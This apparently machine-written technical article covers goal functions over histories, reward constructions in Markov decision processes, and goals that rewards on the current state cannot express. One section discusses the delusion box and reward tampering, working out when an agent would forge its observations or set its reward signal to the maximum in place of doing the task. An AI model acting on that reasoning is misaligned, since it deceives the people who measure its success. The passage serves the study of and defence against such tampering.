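# Goal functions over histories and zero-at-goal rewards in Markov decision processes

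## Decision processes, histories and the running example

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose responses may depend partly on chance. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) calls it the most commonly accepted formalism in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. The agent receives a reward, which is a single number, at each step and tries to maximize the total over the whole run.

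People who set tasks for such agents tend to start from a goal instead. "Bring the parcel to the door" is a condition that a run either meets or doesn't, and whether it does may depend on something that happened many steps earlier. A goal function formalizes such a condition. It takes everything the agent has seen and done so far and returns either "achieved" or "not achieved". A designer can then build a reward from this output, most often a negative amount on every step until the agent achieves the goal and zero from then on.

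### States, actions and chance

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) builds a Markov decision process from a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a reward function and a probability distribution over starting states. A state describes the environment at one moment, and an action is a choice open to the agent in that state. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. For any s and a, these probabilities add up to 1 across all next states s′.

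The word "Markov" refers to an assumption about this table: once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier changes the odds of what comes next. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this Markov property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state has to include every aspect of the past interaction that affects the future. A still photograph of a ball in flight does not meet this requirement because it doesn't show the ball's direction, but adding the ball's velocity supplies the missing information.

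The same chapter defines the environment as everything the agent cannot change at will, which for a robot usually includes its own motors and sensors. The reward computation is also part of the environment, even when the agent knows exactly how it works, because that computation defines the task.

### Reward, return and value

The reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each transition. A complete run of the process, finite or infinite, is a trajectory: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on. If r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second and so forth, the return of the trajectory is

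r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. It makes later rewards count for less, and it keeps an endless sum finite. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the second step contributes 0.9 to the return, and the same reward on the sixth step contributes 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A reward of 1 on every step forever comes to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The textbook chapter also permits γ = 1, a plain sum, provided that the sum still has a definite value, as it does when every run ends.

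Many tasks break into separate attempts, such as trips through a maze. Each attempt, called an episode, ends in a terminal state, and the next one starts afresh. Other tasks go on without limit. To cover both with one formula, the chapter uses an absorbing state, which the process never leaves. A finished episode is treated as having entered an absorbing state where every further reward is zero, so an episode with rewards 1, 1 and 1 has an undiscounted return of 3 whether one adds three terms or infinitely many. The definition of an absorbing state doesn't itself require zero rewards, though. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the process ends up in one of three absorbing states, which give rewards of 1, ½ and −1 respectively at every step forever.

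A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads from a start state to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action swaps the two probabilities. Leaving the good state gives a reward of 1, leaving the bad state gives 0, and both lead straight back to the start. If the agent always chooses the first action, any reward comes on the second step, which also returns the agent to the start. With p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, the value v of the start state therefore satisfies v = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.9² × v, so v = 0.72/0.19, or about 3.79.

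An equation like this one, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, is a Bellman equation. For the best achievable value, the agent's habitual choice gives way to a maximum over actions:

v(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)],

with the sum running over all next states s′.

### Histories, and policies that use them

A history s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₜ is the finite sequence of states and actions up to the present step. It is the beginning of a trajectory, and its last entry is the current state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses observations in place of states, which suits an agent that sees only part of its environment. It defines goals as preferences over histories (strictly, over probability distributions on histories), without reference to a particular environment. On this account, a goal specifies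 which histories are desirable, and the environment limits which of them can happen.

An agent could in principle record everything, so the most general policy maps histories to probability distributions over actions. Grand-Clément starts with this class and then narrows it, first to policies that use only the current state and the step number, and then to stationary policies, which use only the current state. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls stationary policies "memoryless". A stationary policy can still choose its actions at random. If it always picks the same action in a given state, it is also deterministic and can be written as a list with one action per state. A history-dependent policy generally has no such short description, because the number of possible histories grows with every step.

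In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent doesn't need the history to act optimally. With finitely many states and actions, a discounted return and a reward of the form r(s, a, s′), Grand-Clément proves that some stationary deterministic policy does at least as well as every history-dependent one, from every starting state. The core of the proof is an upper bound on the expected return of any policy. Let v be the solution of the Bellman optimality equation, and consider any policy at any history that ends in state s. The expected reward of the next step, plus γ times the expected value v of the state after it, is an average over the actions the policy might choose, so it cannot exceed the value for the best action, which is v(s). Repeating the argument at each step shows that no policy can collect more than v(s) in expectation from s onwards, because discounting shrinks the remaining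 term towards zero.

In this argument, the history affects only the weights in the average. The terms are the same for every history that ends in s, because neither the transition probabilities nor the reward depends on earlier steps. If the reward did depend on earlier steps, the best action might differ between two histories with the same last state, and the proof would no longer hold.

Tasks that require the agent to reach a goal mostly avoid the difficulty. The goal is a set of states, and the agent has achieved it exactly when the current state is in that set. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) uses this form for shortest-path problems, where the goal states are absorbing and cost-free and the agent has to reach one of them at low cost.

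### A robot, a parcel and five cells

Five cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4. A robot starts in cell 2 and on each step moves one cell left or one cell right. Moves never fail, and a move off either end of the row leaves the robot where it is. A parcel lies in cell 0, and the robot's job is to deliver it to cell 4. The robot picks up the parcel on reaching cell 0 and delivers it on reaching cell 4, without a separate action for either. If the robot reaches cell 4 without the parcel, it can still turn back.

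The environment state is the robot's position and nothing more, so there are five states.

The shortest successful run takes 6 steps, 2 to the left and 4 to the right. The robot can also go straight to cell 4 in 2 steps and arrive with nothing.

| Position after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parcel, then deliver | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Go straight to cell 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | | |

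Both runs end in the same state. With two choices per step, there are 2⁶ = 64 histories of six steps. Fifteen of them end in cell 4, but only one of those fifteen delivers the parcel.

The example also shows how the kinds of policy differ. On the successful run the robot is in cell 2 twice, at the start and after step 4, and it must go left the first time and right the second. A deterministic policy that depends only on position makes the same move both times. There are 32 such policies, one for each way of assigning left or right to the five cells, and none of them delivers the parcel. A memoryless policy that tosses a fair coin in every cell does eventually deliver it, but takes 34 steps on average, 14 from cell 2 to cell 0 and 20 from there to cell 4, compared with the minimum of 6. A policy that can also depend on the step number achieves this minimum by going left on the first two steps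 and right from then on. This works only because moves never fail. If the wheels sometimes slipped, the step number would no longer determine whether the robot had been to cell 0. A policy that depends on the history would still work, since it can go left until the history includes cell 0 and right afterwards.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a task with the same structure on a 12-by-9 grid. The agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. In one history, the agent starts at (4, 6), moves left to the machine at (3, 6), moves back, and then moves down twice to the office at (4, 4), where it receives a reward of 1. An agent that started at the same square and only moved down twice would reach the same office but receive no reward. In the paper's formal model, the transition probabilities have the Markov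 property, while the reward and the test for success are functions of the history.

Under the textbook chapter's definition, position alone is arguably not a proper state. The dynamics there cover the next reward as well as the next state, so if the reward depends on the parcel, a state without the parcel leaves out something that matters for the future. Adding the parcel to the state fixes this. The toy robot in *Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (2024), which collects objects and carries them home, has a state of this kind. Its state is a pair, where (12, 0) means that it is at location 12 with empty hands and (7, 1) means that it is at location 7 holding something. The parcel example deliberately leaves out the second number. Position is enough to predict the robot's movements, so it is a natural first choice of state for anyone who models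 the robot before deciding on its task. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) describes the usual solution, which is to add just enough of the history to the state, and reports interest in automating the translation.

### What the example leaves open

Whether a run counts as a success can depend on who judges it and on what evidence. A judge who sees only the robot's final position would pass both the two-step run and the six-step run, while a judge with the full record would pass only the six-step run. The judge need not be the robot. Bowling and colleagues distinguish between goals for which the agent's own observations are enough to compute the reward and goals that belong to a designer, whose experience of the same events may differ from the agent's.

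Tasks differ in what the robot must remember. In the parcel example, it only needs to remember whether it has been to cell 0. An office robot in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) delivers mail or doughnuts on request, so it must remember who asked for what. A hospital robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* might earn its reward by making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, which requires it to remember times as well as events.

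We also need to choose the robot's reward at each step. Parac and colleagues give a reward of 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. For a robot in a maze, the textbook chapter mentions a reward of −1 for every step before escape. If the return is a plain sum, a single reward of 1 gives the same total to a delivery in 6 steps and a delivery in 60, while a reward of −1 per step gives the shorter one a higher total.

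## What a goal function is and how a reward is built from it

Let H be the set of all finite histories. A goal function is a map g from H to {0, 1}. The value g(h), called the verdict on h, is 1 if the goal counts as achieved after the history h and 0 if it does not. H includes the history of zero steps, which contains only the starting state, so a run of six steps has seven verdicts, one before the first move and one after each move.

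For the parcel robot, let g(h) = 1 if cell 0 occurs in h and cell 4 occurs somewhere after it, and let g(h) = 0 otherwise. On the six-step delivery, g is 0 until the last move and 1 after it. On the two-step run straight to cell 4, g stays 0.

A goal set is the special case in which only the last state matters. For a set G of states, g(h) = 1 exactly when the last state of h lies in G. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) uses goals of this kind and replaces the reward function in its decision processes with the set of goal states. A goal function has this form if and only if histories with the same last state always get the same verdict. The parcel goal does not have this form, because the two-step and six-step runs end in the same cell but get different verdicts.

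Five cells allow only 2⁵ = 32 goal sets. A goal function can assign 0 or 1 to each of the robot's 64 six-step histories separately, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible goal functions for histories of that length alone, and most of them can't be described more briefly than by a complete list. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) reports that earlier research concentrated on properties of histories that can be described finitely, especially by formulas in a logical language. *Language and Semantics*, an account of one such language, starts from a set of finite state sequences, which it calls a behaviour, and gives the reward at the end of any sequence in the set. A goal function contains the same information, with the value 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else. It is cruder than the preferences over histories that Bowling and colleagues use, because it sorts histories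 into two classes without ranking those within a class.

### Now, from now on, or at the end

The goal "deliver the parcel" leaves open what the verdict should be after the delivery. A momentary verdict is 1 only while the robot is in cell 4 and has been in cell 0 before. A lasting verdict becomes 1 when the momentary verdict first does and stays 1, so after t steps it equals the maximum of the momentary verdicts up to then. If the robot delivers on step 6 and then walks back for two more steps, the momentary verdict returns to 0 on step 7, while the lasting verdict remains 1.

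| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Momentary verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting verdict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A designer can also judge the run only by the verdict at the end of the episode, which is the last entry in the chosen row. If the episode ends after step 8, the robot fails on the momentary row and succeeds on the lasting one.

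Published formalisms differ in when they give a reward. *Rewarding Behaviors* attaches a reward to a logical formula and gives it in every state where the formula holds, so a condition that stops holding and later holds again is rewarded again. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (2013) can express several options in one specification. In its example, the agent receives 5.2 the first time condition p holds and 7.3 on every step from the first time condition q holds. If p first holds when q has already held, the agent receives both rewards on that step, for a total of 12.5.

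Delivering a parcel suits the lasting reading. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, nothing it does later can undo that, so a judge can declare the goal achieved before the run ends. "Be at the charger" suits the momentary reading if the designer cares about where the robot is rather than where it has been.

The lasting reading does not work for "never enter cell 3". The verdict is already 1 before the robot moves, so the goal would count as achieved at step 0 and remain so even if the robot entered cell 3 on step 1. A judge can settle this goal early only if the robot fails. Success can't be confirmed until the episode ends, and if the episode has no end, no finite history establishes it. "Visit cell 0 exactly once" has the same problem less obviously, since the verdict changes from 0 to 1 on the first visit and back to 0 on the second. The final reading handles both goals, but the robot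 still can't make the delivery without entering cell 3, because every route from cell 0 to cell 4 passes through it.

g depends only on what has happened so far, so the wait can't be avoided by looking ahead. *Rewarding Behaviors* restricts rewards in the same way, so it uses a logic whose formulas refer to the past, unlike the usual temporal logics, whose formulas refer to the future.

### Three rewards from one verdict

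The most direct construction sets the reward for step t to g(hₜ) − 1, where g(hₜ) is the verdict on hₜ, the history after t steps. With a lasting verdict, this is the step-penalty reward, which is −1 on each step before the robot achieves the goal and 0 afterwards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used this reward to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and lift objects. Each goal in the paper has a test on states, and the reward is −1 whenever the test fails.

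In those experiments, the test applies to the state after the action. Under the same rule, the parcel robot receives 0 on its sixth step, so its total reward for the delivery is −5. If the test applied to the situation before each action, the total would be −6, which is minus the hitting time (the number of steps until the robot first achieves the goal). The two totals differ by 1 on every run that succeeds after at least one step, so both conventions rank the successful runs in the same order.

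Another construction pays for the change in the verdict. The reward for step t is g(hₜ) − g(hₜ₋₁), and the total over T steps is

[g(h₁) − g(h₀)] + [g(h₂) − g(h₁)] + … + [g(h_T) − g(h_T₋₁)] = g(h_T) − g(h₀).

When the changes are summed, every verdict between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the goal counts as unachieved at the start, the total is the final verdict. A lasting verdict changes by 1 on the step that achieves the goal and by 0 on all others, which gives the success reward. A momentary verdict can also change by −1, which cancels the earlier reward when the robot leaves cell 4.

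The third construction gives zero reward until the episode ends, then gives a reward of g(h_T). The table shows the rewards from all three constructions for the eight-step run above, using the lasting verdict.

| Reward | Steps 1 to 5 | Step 6 | Step 7 | Step 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict minus 1 | −1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Change in the verdict | 0 each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Single payment at the end | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

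A robot that goes straight to cell 4 and then pushes against the end of the row for the remaining steps would get totals of −8, 0 and 0. With the momentary verdict, the run in the table would have totals of −7, 0 and 0, because the robot has left cell 4 by the end.

For "never enter cell 3", the verdict starts at 1, so the change reward totals g(h_T) − 1. The robot receives −1 on the step that breaks the rule and 0 on every other step. If the reward is instead the verdict minus 1, the robot receives −1 on that step and on every later one. This penalizes an early violation more than a late one, which a designer may not want.

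The change reward and the payment at the end give equal totals only when rewards are summed without discounting. With γ = 0.9, the delivery on step 6 contributes about 0.59 under the change reward, whereas the payment at the end contributes 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. In an episode of 60 steps, the change reward would still contribute 0.59, but the payment at the end would contribute only about 0.002. With discounting, the gain and loss from a momentary verdict also no longer cancel. The robot that delivers and then leaves receives 0.59 on step 6 and loses 0.53 on step 7, so its total is about 0.06 even though the run's final verdict is 0.

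Some designs combine these constructions with a stopping rule. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) give a reward of 1 when the next state lies in the goal set, and they end the episode there. The agent can therefore collect the reward at most once, so the undiscounted return is 1 if it reaches the set within T steps and 0 otherwise. The expected return of a policy is then its probability of success within T steps. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* describes value as directly proportional to the probability of reaching the goal. The proportionality isn't exact, because the paper's definition of value includes a discount factor below 1, which gives a policy that always arrives after two steps a higher value than one that always arrives after six.

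*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) uses a constant reward R₊ for success and another, R₋, for failure, without fixing their values. Setting them to 0 and −1 makes the reward at each step the goal function's output minus 1, while setting them to 1 and 0 makes it the output itself. If episodes have a fixed length, the total rewards under these two choices differ by the same amount for every run. If an episode stops at the goal, the difference depends on how long the run takes, so the choice can change which behaviour is best.

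### Many goals, and verdicts in between

A designer who wants one robot to serve several doors needs a goal function for each door. Let gₓ(h) = 1 if the robot has been in cell 0 and later in cell x during history h, and 0 otherwise. Each history then has one verdict for each x. On the six-step run, the lasting verdict for cell 1 becomes 1 after step 3, and those for cells 2, 3 and 4 become 1 after steps 4, 5 and 6, respectively.

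A goal-conditioned policy takes the goal as an input. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), such a policy maps a finite history and a goal to a probability distribution over actions. The policy and the environment together determine the probability of achieving each goal from a given starting state. Klissarov and colleagues describe a goal in this setting by a vector that identifies it to the policy, a reward on states, and a continuation function that sets the timescale for achieving it.

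Most practical families consist of goal sets. A robot will almost never reach an exact point if positions are continuous, so *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 when the distance to the goal is below a small tolerance. A separate map extracts the part of the state that the goal concerns. If a robot must reach a given x and z at any height y, the map discards y. Andrychowicz and colleagues do the same for the robot arm, where the goal is a position for the object and the arm's joint angles are ignored.

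The verdict can also take values between 0 and 1, for two reasons. One is partial achievement. If fetching the parcel counts for half, the verdict on the six-step run is 0.5 from step 2 and 1 from step 6. The change reward is then 0.5 on each of those two steps, and the verdict minus 1 totals −3, compared with −5 in the all-or-nothing version. A robot that fetches the parcel but never delivers it gets half the reward for success, which the designer may not have intended.

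The other reason is uncertainty about what happened. Suppose the pick-up fails one time in ten and the robot cannot notice when it does. After the six-step run, the probability of a delivery is 0.9, and a graded goal function can return this number. This is the probability that a single run succeeded, given the evidence in its history, whereas a policy's success probability is an average over all the runs the policy might produce.

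### The goal-seeking agent and the delusion box

Evidence is harder to rely on when the agent can influence it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. A goal function that depends only on GPS readings would count the trip as complete.

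In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out when an agent would choose such a shortcut. Their agents are modeled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that is optimal in a certain sense but no computer can run. A utility function u assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected sum of weighted future utilities. For the goal-seeking agent, u depends on the observations alone. It is 1 when the agent achieves the goal, which can happen at most once, and 0 at all other times. This utility is a success reward, because it equals the change in a lasting verdict. In their argument, the weights halve with every step, so a goal achieved after n steps is worth 2⁻ⁿ.

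The delusion box is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, a command to the environment and a program for the box. Initially the box passes every observation through unchanged.

Suppose the parcel robot's observations come from a camera at the door, and the goal function returns 1 as soon as an image shows the parcel there. Honest delivery takes six steps and is worth at most 2⁻⁶ = 1/64. The robot needs only one forged image if it uses the box. It assigns probability P to the box existing, so trying the box is worth at least P × ½, which exceeds 1/64 when P is above 1/32. In general, if the shortest string of observations that satisfies the goal has length m and the honest route takes l steps, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(m − l), if not sooner.

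The bound is cautious because it assumes the robot gets nothing if the box does not exist. If a failed attempt takes one step and the robot can still make the delivery afterwards, trying the box is worth P/2 + (1 − P)/128, and the break-even probability falls to 1/63.

Judging a longer record helps a little. If the goal function requires a reading of cell 0 followed by a reading of cell 4, the robot must forge two observations, and the bound rises to 1/16. If the function also rejects records in which the robot jumps between distant cells, the shortest acceptable forgery has six readings, and the bound becomes 2⁰ = 1, which no probability can exceed. Forgery then no longer saves time, but the utility function doesn't rank honest delivery above it either.

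Ring and Orseau apply similar reasoning to other agents. A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can use the box to set that reward to its maximum of 1. If it would otherwise expect an average reward of r̄, it uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is 2/3 for an average of one half. It can leave the rest of its observations intact, whereas the goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations its goal function depends on and so no longer sees the real ones. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of its environment avoids constant use of the box, because forged observations teach it nothing about that environment.

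Ring and Orseau support these conclusions with arguments, and they don't claim that all of them are proofs. The conclusions also assume that the agent has explored enough for P to be as high as the argument requires. When Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code, it is less clear what the goal-seeking agent would do. It might look for a safe place before using the box, or it might pursue the goal honestly if that isn't too dangerous.

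### Utility on an inferred model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that utility should depend on what the observations imply about the world. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history of actions and observations. It then computes utility on the states of that model, including states that it cannot observe directly. If q is the inferred model and z a possible history of its internal states, then

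u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over all such z. When u_q is 1 for success and 0 for failure, u(h) is the probability of success given the history. It is a graded verdict of the kind that returned 0.9 for the parcel robot.

This works only if the history includes actions. If a robot forges an image of the parcel, its history contains the command that produced the forgery. Under an accurate model, the command explains the image, so the image doesn't change the probability that the parcel is at the door.

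Hibbard shows in two small examples that an agent with such a utility function leaves the box off. In the simpler example, the agent can directly observe a bit in the environment. The bit keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the current bit. By watching the bit, it can predict three steps out of four correctly and guess the other, which gives an average of (3 + ½)/4 = 0.875. With the box switched on, it can no longer see the bit, and its average drops to 0.5.

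The agent in this example bets on the bit at every step, so accurate observations always help it. The delivery example supports the argument less well. If the robot's estimate is 0.9, looking at the door will change it to 1 or 0, but the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes is still 0.9. Looking raises the robot's expected utility only if the robot can go back for the parcel when the estimate drops to 0. Hibbard notes a related limit in deterministic worlds, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without further observations and has no reason to value them.

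The larger difficulty is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned the model. Hibbard proposes to start from a specification, such as a person's name, description and photograph, and to let the agent search its learned model for a matching structure. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method therefore needs prior assumptions about the environment and won't work in an arbitrary one, though Hibbard expects designers to make adequate assumptions about the physical world. Hibbard also points out that a goal function on observations needs such knowledge, since a designer who knows nothing about an environment cannot say which observations would indicate success in it. That seems right, so both approaches depend on the designer's knowledge. The two examples are still the only evidence that model-based utility prevents self-delusion,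 and there is no proof for a broad class of agents.

An inaccurate model also causes problems. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Improving a model can cause problems too. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, which calls Hibbard's proposal a belief-based reward, describes two models that represent the same 90 per cent confidence with the numbers in reverse order, one as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces one with the other, an unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour.

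*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the model-based proposal and evaluates utility at every step, so the agent has a continuing task and no final goal. It also explains that such a utility must be a function of the entire history because the agent infers its model from all of it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) instead treat the reward signal as evidence from which the agent learns a utility function. They remove the incentive to manipulate the signal by constraining the agent's actions with a condition defined through its beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as manipulation.

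*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* also considers rewards computed directly from the full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can give reward only as long as the agent's history matches that policy, so tampering brings no reward. For the parcel robot, that would mean rewarding only two moves left followed by four moves right. According to the paper, this has little practical use because programming the policy directly would usually be easier. A useful goal function must recognize a delivery by any route, which requires a history with enough information to tell a real delivery from a forged one. Inferring a model doesn't relax this requirement, because the agent's beliefs cannot contain more information than the history they are based on.

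## Goals that no reward on the current state can express

The runs 2-3-4 and 2-1-0-1-2-3-4 end with the same move, from cell 3 to cell 4. If the states are positions, a reward of the form r(s, a, s′) gives that move the same value whether the robot delivers the parcel or arrives with nothing.

Splitting the errand into one reward for entering cell 0 and another for entering cell 4 does not work, whatever the amounts. Grand-Clément's result on discounted returns implies that every reward on positions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. None of the 32 such policies delivers the parcel, so some policy that never delivers it earns at least as much as any policy that does.

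Fetch-then-deliver can be optimal only if some unwanted policies are optimal too. An optimal policy makes only moves that reach the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. The six-step delivery uses both moves in cell 1 and both moves in cell 2, so if it is optimal, left and right must be equally good in those cells. That makes it optimal as well for a robot to step back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever.

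*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a general rule for which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. If a designer lists the acceptable actions for each state separately, the policies that keep to these lists are exactly the optimal policies for some reward, such as one that gives 0 for a listed action and −1 for any other. Conversely, the optimal policies for any reward can be described by such lists, because they all share the same action values. A designer therefore can't use a reward to make an action acceptable in one state only when the agent chooses a particular action in another. No such reward can make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy either.

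### Short episodes and the exchange of endings

The argument so far depends on the run having no time limit. In an episode of six steps, the best move can depend on how many steps remain, and a reward on positions can give the delivery a higher total than any other run. Suppose the move from cell 1 to cell 0 earns 1, the move from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 10, every move made in cell 4 earns −20, and all other moves earn 0. The delivery totals 11, and no other run totals more than 10. This works because only one of the 64 runs visits cell 0 and then reaches cell 4.

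With eight steps, the designer can no longer give every delivery the same total and every other run a lower one. Consider these four runs, in which a repeated 4 means that the robot pushes against the end of the row:

| Run | Positions | Delivers? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2-1-0-1-2-3-4-4-4 | Yes |
| B | 2-1-2-1-0-1-2-3-4 | Yes |
| C | 2-1-2-1-2-3-4-4-4 | No |
| D | 2-1-0-1-0-1-2-3-4 | Yes |

In all four runs, the robot is in cell 1 after three steps. Run C joins the first three moves of B to the last five of A, and run D joins the first three of A to the last five of B. A and B together therefore contain the same moves at the same steps as C and D together, so the two pairs have equal combined returns, with or without discounting. If A, B and D each have return x, then C must also have return x, even though the robot never fetches the parcel in C.

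### Order, avoidance, deadlines, repetition and counts

Order is one of several features of a history that the last move may not determine. Each row of the next table gives two histories that end with the move from cell 3 to cell 4 but get different verdicts. The last column shows whether some reward on positions still makes the right behaviour, and only that behaviour, optimal when there is no time limit.

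| Goal | Achieved | Not achieved | Right behaviour from a position reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: enter cell 0, then cell 4 | 2-1-0-1-2-3-4 | 2-3-4 | No |
| Avoidance: reach cell 4 without entering cell 0 first | 2-3-4 | 2-1-0-1-2-3-4 | Yes, with a reward in cell 4 and a penalty in cell 0 |
| Deadline: reach cell 4 within three steps | 2-3-4 | 2-1-2-3-4 | Yes, with a discounted reward in cell 4 |
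| Repetition: enter cell 4 at least twice | 2-3-4-3-4 | 2-3-4 | Yes, with a reward for each entry |
| Exact count: enter cell 4 exactly twice | 2-3-4-3-4 | 2-3-4-3-4-3-4 | No |

So a goal can depend on the history even when a simpler reward leads to the right behaviour. A reward on the current state cannot express the goal of entering cell 4 exactly twice, for the same reason that it cannot express a goal about order. The robot would have to leave cell 4 after its first entry and stay there after its second.

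The deadline row holds only if moves never fail. Suppose a robot must cross a gap, either by a bridge that takes three steps or by a jump that takes one step and works half the time, leaving the robot where it was if it fails. With three steps left, the robot should take the bridge, which is certain to work, because three attempts at the jump succeed with probability 7/8. With two steps left, the bridge takes too long, so the robot should jump. If earlier delays make its arrival time uncertain, the robot needs to know the time as well as its position to choose correctly.

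### Three kinds of task and a test

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied the problem for tasks in general. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward on the latest transition. They consider three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which must have a higher value than every policy outside the set;
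- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length, which may also leave some pairs unranked.

A ranking of trajectories can depend on how the agent reaches a goal as well as whether it does. For each kind of task they studied, Abel and colleagues found an example that no reward on the latest transition can express.

Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. Write V₁₂ for the value of the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. If every action leads to the other state, then

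V₁₂ = [r(s₀, 1) + γr(s₁, 2)] / (1 − γ²),

and the other three values have the same form. It follows that V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the two unacceptable ones must be optimal as well, since neither can exceed the maximum. Abel and colleagues state that no change to the transition probabilities or the discount factor makes this task expressible. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid fails for the same reason.

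In another of the paper's examples, Alice accepts only one of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can give the two policies different values at the start state, but this is less troubling because they never behave differently.

Whether a reward can express a goal can depend on whether all acceptable policies must have equal value. Suppose Alice accepts every policy in the two-state example except the one that always takes action 2. If the three acceptable policies must have equal value, the unacceptable one has that value as well. If their values may differ, Alice can give action 1 a higher reward than action 2 in both states, which gives the unacceptable policy the lowest value.

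Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a reward for a given task or shows that none exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. The policy's value is the sum of ρ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions. The environment and the policy determine ρ, so a requirement such as one policy having a higher value than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The procedure then uses a linear program, a standard method for optimizing under such inequalities, to search for rewards that satisfy all of them with the largest margin. These rewards express the task if the margin is positive; otherwise, no reward does.

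For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure compares them only with policies that differ from one of them in a single state, rather than comparing every pair. This is enough because a series of single-state improvements can turn any policy into an optimal one, and a series that starts outside the acceptable set must pass through one of these neighbours before it enters. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

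The test becomes harder if the rewards may take only a few values. For rankings of policies, Abel and colleagues prove that this restricted problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Success rewards and step penalties have only two values each, so a designer who insists on one of them can't rely on the fast general procedure. The designer also has to know the environment, because some tasks can be expressed in each of several environments separately but not by a single reward that works in all of them.

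To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the policies within a set became less alike. These figures don't show how often a designer would meet the problem, because the sets were drawn at random and not from the tasks people want done.

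Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic memoryless policies, and no such policy on positions delivers the parcel. The task therefore can't be stated as a set of acceptable policies on positions, but it can be stated as a ranking of trajectories. Their procedure would find a reward for the six-step version and show that none exists for the eight-step version with equal totals.

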